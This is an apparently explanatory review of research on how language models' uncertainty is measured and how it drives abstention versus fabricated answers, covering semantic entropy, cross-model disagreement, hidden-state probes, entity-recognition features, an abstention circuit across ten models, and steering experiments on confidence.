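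Semantic energy, the logit-based score described earlier, is slightly better at detecting these errors. Ma and colleagues tested it on questions where all the samples had the same meaning. In some datasets, these answers were wrong nearly half the time. Semantic energy's AUROC was between 0.589 and 0.667, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy, so it still misranked at least a third of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

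Comparing different models can help more, because they often make different mistakes. In tests by Tan and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. If one model always gives the engineer's birth year as 1841 and another always gives 1838, each model's answers have an entropy of zero, but pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives an entropy of 0.69.

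Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score:

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between one model's answers and the answers of a group of models

Hamidieh and colleagues used two answers from each of five models, the same total as ten answers from one. Even among the 5% of questions on which a model's own answers varied least, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than correct ones did. On SimpleQA, comparing models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain on TruthfulQA was small. They attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but models that learned the same misconception would also agree with one another.

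A second model can also judge an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the first model's answer and calculated its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability that the second model gives token t. In one example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5 7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which raises the perplexity. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity scored 0.772 and Llama's own entropy scored 0.859.

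Evidence from a sound outside source doesn't depend on what any model has learned. Liu used a small entailment model to compare replies with TruthfulQA's reference answers and got an AUROC of 0.582 overall, and 0.678 in the categories where token entropy failed. Those figures are low for a method that is given the reference answers, which suggests that the entailment model often misjudged whether a reply matched them. A real system would also have to find its own sources.

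Giving Liu's model documents before it answered had a much larger effect, raising its word-overlap score from 0.123 to 0.783 on 100 questions that required combining several facts. Token entropy did not predict which questions would benefit (its AUROC was 0.485), so a system that searches only when the model seems uncertain would miss many questions that documents would help it answer.

Long replies create another version of the problem. Once a model has written that the engineer was born in Leeds in 1841, it may invent a school there, and new samples from that point start from the same false premise. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run of false claims with the later ones. There were nearly four times as many later claims, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A detector that catches the first false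 claim may therefore miss most of the rest.

### What this means for abstention

Ten identical answers can mean that the training text strongly supported one answer, that post-training removed the alternatives, or both, but neither makes the answer true. In the earlier example, a rule that requires ten matching replies would withhold the popular answer 89% of the time before preference training and only 28% of the time afterwards, though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

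Consistent abstention is equally hard to interpret. Liu notes that commercial models may give fixed refusals, which would also put every reply in one group. A model that strongly tends to abstain could do so in all ten runs, even on a question it can answer. A strong tendency to answer could likewise produce the same false date ten times.

One way to check for the second habit is to ask about invented people. If a model gives the same birth year ten times for someone who never existed, its consistency can't come from knowing the date. Developers could also try to train models so that agreement between samples is a better sign of correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes one reward for correct answers and another that encourages samples to agree when they are right but not when they are wrong. This method requires reference answers, so it can't directly correct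 a misconception that those answers also contain.

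## What the model encodes before its first word

Semantic entropy and voting both need a model to answer the same question several times. But the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, and it fixes the probabilities of the first token. A model's tendency to abstain in some runs and fabricate in others should therefore be detectable from that state before sampling begins.

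Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that late hidden states must encode whether a model is about to abstain, because the model itself computes that decision. But whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. Experiments are needed to determine whether a simple classifier can extract either kind of information.

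### Predicting disagreement from one hidden state

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Semantic Entropy Probes* uses one to predict whether a model's sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant.

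To collect training data, the researchers had a model answer each question greedily and saved its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed their semantic entropy by counting, and labelled it high or low. The labels require no reference answers because they describe only how much the model's answers vary.

Researchers trained probes at two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. The probes at the end of the answer had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set, and those at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse. So one pass through the prompt gives a fair indication of how much ten samples would disagree.

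The type of question explains some of this success. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B scored very highly even in early layers. Many BioASQ questions ask for a yes or a no, which leaves little room for different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising such questions.

Another test gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. The researchers added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. One probe used the model's state after the answer to estimate the chance of high entropy. Its estimates were mostly near 0.9 without the passages and lower with them, even though it was trained without such passages.

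The probes can also flag false answers. On question sets not in the training data, their AUROCs for short answers were about 8 to 10 points higher than those of probes trained directly on correctness, but they still performed worse than semantic entropy itself, which requires generating ten extra answers per question.

The probes' labels don't distinguish ten abstentions from ten identical dates, a weakness they share with semantic entropy. Training one probe on the share of abstentions and another on the entropy among the remaining answers would distinguish the two cases.

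Other researchers have adapted the idea. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains such probes for programming tasks and groups the sampled programs by what they do when run. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which aims to speed up text generation, found that hidden states cluster by how probable a meaning is and trained a predictor to estimate that probability without sampling.

Probing a model's hidden state before it answers may be useful mainly because it saves computation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested such a probe on models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Adding the probe did not measurably improve a prediction based on features of the question and the agreement, length and token probabilities of four finished answers.

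### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about uncertainty, but not where the information comes from. One source is whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study this in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

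Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features responded this way across all four entity types, and the clearest were in the middle layers.

These features also affect whether a model abstains. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model abstained on nearly all the questions. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

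The unknown-entity feature seems to work partly by interfering with recall. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts from the entity's name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known.

Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which the model got exactly one fact right, so their study provides little direct evidence about partly known entities. These entities seem the most likely to produce a mixture of abstentions and answers.

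In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar to Claude, so it abstained when asked which sport he plays. When it was asked about Michael Jordan, features for his name suppressed the default, and it answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

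The pathway can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Claude abstained when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. It had abstained without any suppression when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

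This suggests why a model might abstain inconsistently. If the bridge engineer's name is slightly familiar, it might partly suppress the default and make abstaining and answering about equally likely, so the model would do each in some runs. This explanation is an inference, because the Anthropic researchers traced individual replies and did not measure how often Claude abstained on a repeated question.

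Their account is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude abstain on the Michael Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

Not all models abstain by default. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on 784 questions. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended. It always attempted an answer on obscure older facts, and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, abstaining on 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that post-training determines the default. Llama 3's post-training included examples of abstaining on questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemma 2 also mentions training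 data that encourages abstention. According to Kazei, the report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar.

### The margin in ten models

Features for familiar names explain some abstentions, but a model may also need to abstain when a passage lacks the answer or when nobody knows it. In their September 2026 study of the commit-abstain circuit, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components behind all these decisions in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

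The study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no established answer because they concern the future or unsolved problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require the model to combine several documents, one of which is missing.

The commit-abstain margin, measured at the end of each question's prompt, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. Scores ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Every model therefore encoded some information about answerability before generating its first word.

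Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B, and abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. A model can rank questions well and still have the cutoff between answering and abstaining in the wrong place. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.875, but its margin favoured abstaining on 74% of the questions it could have answered from the documents. A higher tendency to answer would have corrected many of those decisions.

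Some of the answers counted in the 27% are defensible, so the figure is not a rate of fabrication. One question labelled unanswerable asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that they can, which is at least reasonable. Another question follows a passage about Labour losing many of its key figures, and asks whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the question's false premise. Nguyen and colleagues count both replies as failures to abstain.

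### Finding the components behind the margin

The last hidden state is a sum of outputs from all the model's attention heads and its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The margin can therefore be split up in the same way:

margin = κ + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ is the sum of a few small terms that belong to no component. Positive contributions favour answering and negative ones favour abstaining. In the multiple sclerosis example, the margin was 7.94, and a single MLP block in layer 19 contributed 8.27. Without it, the margin would have been slightly negative.

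To find the components that matter across many questions, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each candidate component. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output, so 0 switches it off. They left the model's own weights unchanged and adjusted the gates in three steps:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
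2. They continued this training while pushing every gate towards 1. If a gate stayed below 0.5 despite the pressure, they classed its component as abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they pushed every gate towards 0. If a gate stayed above 0.5, they classed its component as commitment-promoting, meaning that it favours answering.

They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it got the same label at least eight times. The resulting circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. On its own, it gave the margin the correct sign for 88% of test questions. The exceptions mostly had small margins. Their average absolute margin was 1.3 logits, compared with 6.1 for the rest.

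### When answering and abstaining components act

Answering components tend to come earlier in the network than abstaining ones. The circuits contain about as many of each overall, but the first 70% of the layers had on average 2.5 answering components for each abstaining one. The pattern varies between models. In Gemma 3 4B, the ratio was 1.2 in those layers and 1.4 over the whole network, so there is little sign that answering components come earlier.

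Nguyen and colleagues also added up the contributions layer by layer for unanswerable questions. The running total moved towards answering for the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. It then fell sharply on questions where the model abstained. On questions it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell, but not far enough for the model to abstain. Ling and colleagues saw a similarly late rise in the score for "Unknown" in their logic puzzles.

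They conclude that models fail to abstain because the components that favor abstaining act late and are too weak to overcome the preference for answering that has already built up. To test this, they removed each type of component and counted the test questions on which the model switched between answering and abstaining.

| Components removed | Changed from abstaining to answering | Changed from answering to abstaining | Average change in AUROC |
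|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answering | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit lowered the AUROC by about 0.07, so the answering components matter for distinguishing the two kinds of question.

The changes in behaviour support the conclusion less well. Removing abstaining components should make models answer more often, and on average it did, but two models account for the average increase. In Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, about half of all questions changed from abstaining to answering. In the other eight models, an average of about 9% of questions changed in each direction, and in four of those models the removal made abstention more common.

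Removing answering components also made models answer more, despite the components' name. This may be because the gating method classes a component by comparing its contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether it favours answering. For example, a component that contributes −1 to the margin on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones favours abstaining on both, but the method would class it as an answering component because its contribution is higher on answerable questions. Removing it would raise the margin on both kinds of question, but more on unanswerable ones, which would produce both the extra answers and the lower AUROC.

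Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a component favours answering on both kinds of question but counts as abstaining. They don't report how many components in their circuits are like this.

### Strengthening the components

They also tripled the abstaining components' outputs, which cut mistaken answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable questions. Tripling the answering components' outputs had the reverse effect. In both cases, the sum of the two error rates stayed about the same.

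At a multiplier of 1,000, the answering components eliminated nearly all the needless abstentions they were tested on. With the abstaining components, the model still wrongly answered about 26% of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that abstaining signals are inherently weaker.

Another explanation is that they count only 17 first tokens as abstaining and every other token in the vocabulary as answering. If an enormous multiplier scrambles a model's output, the top token will almost certainly not be one of those 17, so even nonsense would count as an answer.

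### Comparing the circuit with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy did poorly on the same task, with an average AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the margin on the same test questions. Its averages for individual models ranged from 0.42 to 0.60. These scores are weak evidence of how well it detects confabulations, because the task was to recognise unanswerable questions, and semantic entropy is low whenever a model responds consistently, whether it abstains or answers.

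A small classifier using the contributions of the circuit's components did better than the margin, with an AUROC of 0.864. A similar classifier using components from outside the circuit reached only 0.757. The circuit's contributions therefore contain information about answerability that the model loses when it adds them together.

Using the classifier to decide when to abstain raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4%. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The classifier reads activations from before any sampling, so a system that followed it would make the same decision every time it got the same prompt. If that decision was to answer, the system would still give different dates in different runs.

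### From a margin to an abstention rate

The measured margins can be used to estimate how often a model would abstain if it sampled its replies. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable KUQ question. According to the two-token formula given earlier, it would abstain on about 4% of runs at temperature 1 and 16% at temperature 2. Ten runs at temperature 1 would include at least one abstention about a third of the time.

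Nguyen and colleagues also report each model's average margin on the unanswerable questions where it favoured answering. The table shows the same formula applied to three of these averages.

| Model | Average margin | Abstention at temperature 1 | Abstention at temperature 2 | Ten runs mixed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.48 | 19% | 32% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.55 | 3% | 14% | 25% |
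| Gemma 3 4B | 11.75 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

If these estimates are right, the models differ greatly in how much repeating a question would reveal. Someone who asked Qwen such a question ten times would usually see it abstain at least once. Gemma would nearly always answer all ten times, although its margin has no better basis.

These percentages are inferred, because Nguyen and colleagues decoded greedily and so never observed how often a model abstained on a repeated question. The formula also counts only the strongest token on each side. If five answering tokens were tied as most likely in the KUQ example, the abstention rate at temperature 1 would be under 1% instead of 4%, and a top-p cut-off of 0.95 would remove abstention. The true average rates are probably higher than those in the table, because averaging hides the questions with the smallest margins, which would produce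 most of the abstentions.

The estimates would be easy to test with open-weight models. A researcher could sample each question a hundred times and compare the share of abstentions with the share predicted from the margin.

The circuit results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the classifier's gains on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but these are still much smaller than the leading commercial systems. They also studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. The question about the bridge engineer's birth date has a correct answer that the model lacks, and the margin may behave differently on such questions. In a model that reasons before answering, the first token begins the reasoning, so researchers would have to measure the margin at the start of the answer, after the runs have diverged.

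### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe that uses hidden states to predict whether a model will abstain or answer wrongly may succeed by picking up features of the question that have little to do with the model's uncertainty. Kazei checked for this by training other classifiers on the question alone, using its words, length, topic and any year it mentioned. The probe beat the best of these by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B its lead was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

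On Qwen, the probe seems mainly to detect the reply's opening word. The ten tokens it most associated with abstention were all versions of "as", because the model's abstentions nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". That word isn't on Nguyen and colleagues' list of 17 abstaining tokens, so their margin would misclassify these replies. A list of abstaining tokens needs to be checked for each new model.

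Kazei then changed the hidden state in the direction the probe had found. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, a strong push made 97% of replies open like an abstention, but only 30% were abstentions. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the reply to start with the usual abstention opening, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins, but it doesn't supply missing facts and often doesn't prevent a fabrication.

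*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar gap between detecting a property and controlling it. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes separated true from false answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers then pushed hidden states either along each probe's direction or along the difference between the average states for true and false answers. When both pushes disturbed unrelated text equally, the probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much. An accurate probe can thus rely partly on features that have little influence on what the model writes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines whether confidence drives abstention or merely accompanies it.

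The probing study also tested whether hidden states can be used to predict which errors will vary between runs. The models answered 4,000 questions about obscure facts, once greedily and five times by sampling, and were allowed to say "I don't know". A probe on the hidden state before the answer flagged errors that recurred in at most two of the five samples 21 to 32 percentage points more often than errors that recurred in at least four. But the entropy of the first token's probabilities separated the two groups at least as well.

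Pushing the hidden state towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on the errors that varied, but by only 2 to 5 points on the errors that the models kept repeating. Even a random push of similar size turned more of the varying errors into abstentions than of the repeated ones, which suggests that many of the varying errors were already close to the boundary between answering and abstaining.

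## Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

Even if a probe can read uncertainty from a model's hidden states, that uncertainty may not affect whether the model answers or abstains. A Google DeepMind team led by Dharshan Kumaran tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

### Four phases with the same questions

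The team turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one correct and three false options. For the winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the false options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each replied with a single number. The experiment had four phases:

1. The models had to pick one of the four options. The team recorded the probability of the chosen option, then separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words.
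2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. Gemma answered 500 of these questions again while the team altered its hidden states.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

The team measured confidence in the first phase because the abstention option in the second phase takes probability away from the answers. Low confidence measured in the second phase might therefore result from the choice to abstain rather than cause it.

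The raw probabilities were much too high, so the team calibrated them by dividing the logits by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o), which they chose using 1,000 other questions.

The prompt in the second phase included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question actually had a correct option. Wording like this can raise abstention by itself, as it did in the logic puzzles with an "Unknown" option, so the abstention rates below apply only to this prompt.

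### GPT-4o's abstention curve

With the fifth option available, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. That is a small gain for so many abstentions. If its choices otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

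GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence in the first phase had been low. The team described the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

abstention probability = 1 / (1 + exp((confidence − threshold) / policy temperature))

The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, about 77% for GPT-4o. The team calls it implicit because the prompt didn't include one. The policy temperature, which is unrelated to sampling temperature, measures how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. A value near zero would mean a sharp cutoff. GPT-4o's was 20 percentage points, so each 20-point rise in confidence divided the odds of abstaining by about 2.7.

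| Confidence | Abstention, main fit | Abstention, confidence-only fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 58% |
| 64% | 66% | 41% |
| 77% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 34% | 16% |

The last column uses a simpler fit from the paper's supplement. In this fit, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain at 56% confidence, instead of 77%. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence should average close to its accuracy of 64%. At that confidence, one fit gives an abstention rate above the actual 56.6% and the other gives one below it. The threshold is therefore uncertain, but both fits have almost the same slope.

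### Why the curve doesn't describe repeated runs

The team interprets the gradual slope as a soft, probabilistic transition. But they asked GPT-4o each question only once, using greedy decoding, so on any one question it either answered or abstained. The 79% in the table means that GPT-4o would abstain on about 79 of every 100 different questions for which its confidence was 50%. The team sampled DeepSeek's replies at a temperature of 0.7, but also only once per question.

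Two very different patterns of repeated replies to those 100 questions would fit the same curve. GPT-4o might always abstain on 79 of them and always answer the other 21. Or it might have a 79% chance of abstaining on each one, in which case ten runs of the same question would include both abstentions and answers about 90% of the time.

A sharp cutoff could also produce a gradual curve if it applied to an internal signal that the team's confidence measure only partly captured. There is some evidence for this in Gemma, whose activations just before it answered in the first phase helped predict whether it would abstain in the second, even after the team accounted for its token probabilities and stated confidence.

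Calibration makes the curve even harder to apply to repeated runs, because a rerun at temperature 1 would use the original logits, not the ones divided by 4.1. Suppose GPT-4o's calibrated confidence in one option is 50%, and the other three options share the rest equally. With the original logits, it would pick that option in about 97% of runs.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much abstention would vary in Gemma, whose constant was 5.1. For the steering experiment, the team selected two groups of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. The table shows each group's average calibrated probability and the abstention rate it implies at temperature 1, assuming the same constant applied and the other three options were equally likely.

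| Group | Best answer | Abstaining | Implied abstention rate | Ten runs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 29% | 27% | 39% | 99% |
| High confidence | 64% | 12% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

These are averages, so individual questions in each group will differ. Still, they suggest that one smooth curve can include some questions on which a model would constantly switch between answering and abstaining, and others on which it almost never would.

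To connect the curve to repeated runs, one could sample each question a hundred times at temperature 1, with the options in a fixed order, and compare its abstention rate with its confidence from the first phase. The slope would reflect only differences between questions if nearly every rate were close to 0% or 100%, but would partly reflect variation between runs if many rates were intermediate. Since each reply is a single number, the uncalibrated probability of option 5 would provide this rate without sampling. The team ran GPT-4o 20 times on every question to measure difficulty, but they shuffled the options and recorded accuracy, not abstention.

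### Steering Gemma's hidden states

The curve shows that confidence predicts abstention, but both could depend on something else. To test for a causal effect, the team used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states as it processes a prompt. They subtracted Gemma's average hidden state on the 25 low-confidence questions from its average on the 25 high-confidence ones. They then added this vector, or its opposite, while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

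Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Abstention changed steadily with the strength of the steering, which would be surprising if steering merely disrupted the model. However, of the questions it answered, Gemma got 59.2% right under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% right under the strongest high-confidence steering. Steering therefore changed how many questions Gemma answered far more than how well it chose which ones to answer.

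The team then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer, and 26.2% to a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence. They concluded that steering mainly changes Gemma's confidence and leaves how Gemma uses it to decide whether to abstain largely unchanged.

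The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. With greedy decoding, Gemma abstains when option 5 is more probable than every answer. The first intermediate variable measures the change in the gap between option 5 and the best answer, so it is bound to explain much of the effect. The steering vector has a related problem, because the team chose the two groups of questions by this same gap. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention, but that direction could represent a preference for option 5 instead of low confidence.

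### Instructed thresholds and the prompt that failed

In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction precisely. A model that did would reach an even split when the stated threshold equalled its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted relationship was

stated threshold at an even split = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, the even split came at a stated threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained when the instruction told it to answer. At 60% confidence, the even split came at only about 10%. The policy temperature was 31 points, which is more gradual than in the second phase.

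| Model | Abstained, phase 2 | Implicit threshold, phase 2 | Policy temperature, phase 2 | Stated threshold at an even split, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 20 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 18 points | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 18 points | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 22 points | 67% |

Gemma's result in the last column depends on a second prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 raised abstention above 80% at that threshold, so the effect wasn't unique to the chosen prompt. But because the team picked the prompt for its strong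 effect, the result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, not that it usually does. The team left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase.

### What stated confidence adds

The confidence ratings from the first phase came from a separate prompt that showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were poor at separating GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for calibrated token probabilities. Yet adding them to token probabilities and the other measures improved predictions of abstention in all four models. The ratings therefore reflect something that affects abstention but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

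Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, including four that reason before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC on average, while token probabilities had no such gap.

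The ratings may predict abstention better than correctness because a model abstains whenever its rating falls below a cutoff. This could happen even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. Kumaran tested whether the ratings are only such estimates by removing the part of each rating that token probabilities could explain, using the four non-reasoning models. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (AUROC 0.49). This makes it unlikely that the ratings are only estimates of correctness, provided that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether it is right.

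The confidence rating may summarise an assessment the model has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gather information about confidence from the answer's tokens, store it at the first position after the answer, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a rating.

Kumaran trained probes at that position in Gemma 4 31B, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later show its answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. Along the direction that best predicted this choice, the questions formed two fairly distinct clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the questions, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. This suggests that the choice was already nearly settled on most questions, so repeating only the final step would rarely change it. A probe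 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, predicted the choice with an AUROC of only 0.68. If a rerun sampled a different answer, the choice about whether to show it could also change.

The same study has better steering evidence. Kumaran found a direction separating the hidden states of answers with high and low confidence ratings, again taken before any mention of abstaining, and removed the part that overlapped with token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Since this direction came from prompts without an abstention option, it is less likely to represent a simple preference for that option.

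### Comparison with animal decisions

The design of these experiments comes from research on animals. In one animal experiment, a rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start another trial, and its willingness to wait indicates its confidence. The same mixture produces a slightly different internal signal each time, so the rat may wait on one trial and leave on the next.

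A model's logits don't vary in this way, so in the July 2026 follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details of images instead. In one task, a model had to say which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast. They kept the difference in contrast fixed but generated a new noise pattern for every image. They then tested whether the gap between the two answers' logits behaved like a measurement of the model's internal evidence.

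Such a reading should meet two tests. First, among images with the same difference in contrast, answers with a larger gap should be more likely to be right. Second, as the difference in contrast grows, the gap should widen for correct answers but narrow for wrong ones. It should narrow for wrong answers because a clear image usually produces strong evidence for the correct side, so irrelevant details rarely push the evidence past the boundary, and then only slightly.

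Qwen 2.5 7B passed both tests on the contrast, size and shape tasks. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 produced similar results, except that Gemma 3's gap on wrong answers to the contrast task stayed flat instead of narrowing. Qwen and Gemma 3 also passed when asked which of two cities had more people, a question that depends on memory, though Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time there.

When models had to compare counts of objects or find a particular object in blurred images of more complex scenes, they were still more likely to be right when the gap was larger. But the gap on wrong answers didn't narrow as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no clear prediction. The strong interpretation of the logits as internal evidence is therefore limited to simple choices.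 A question about an engineer's birth date, with no options supplied, is even less like the tasks they tested.

They also gave Qwen its own answers to the contrast task and told it to abstain unless an answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, so it applied a far stricter standard than 60%. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time. They chose this instruction because other prompts made Qwen nearly always keep its answer or nearly always abstain.

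Qwen's abstentions did depend on the logit gap. On 91.6% of trials, its choices matched a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest gaps, compared with about 78% expected by chance. But the variation came from different images, so this experiment also doesn't show how often Qwen would change its choice if it saw the same image and answer again.

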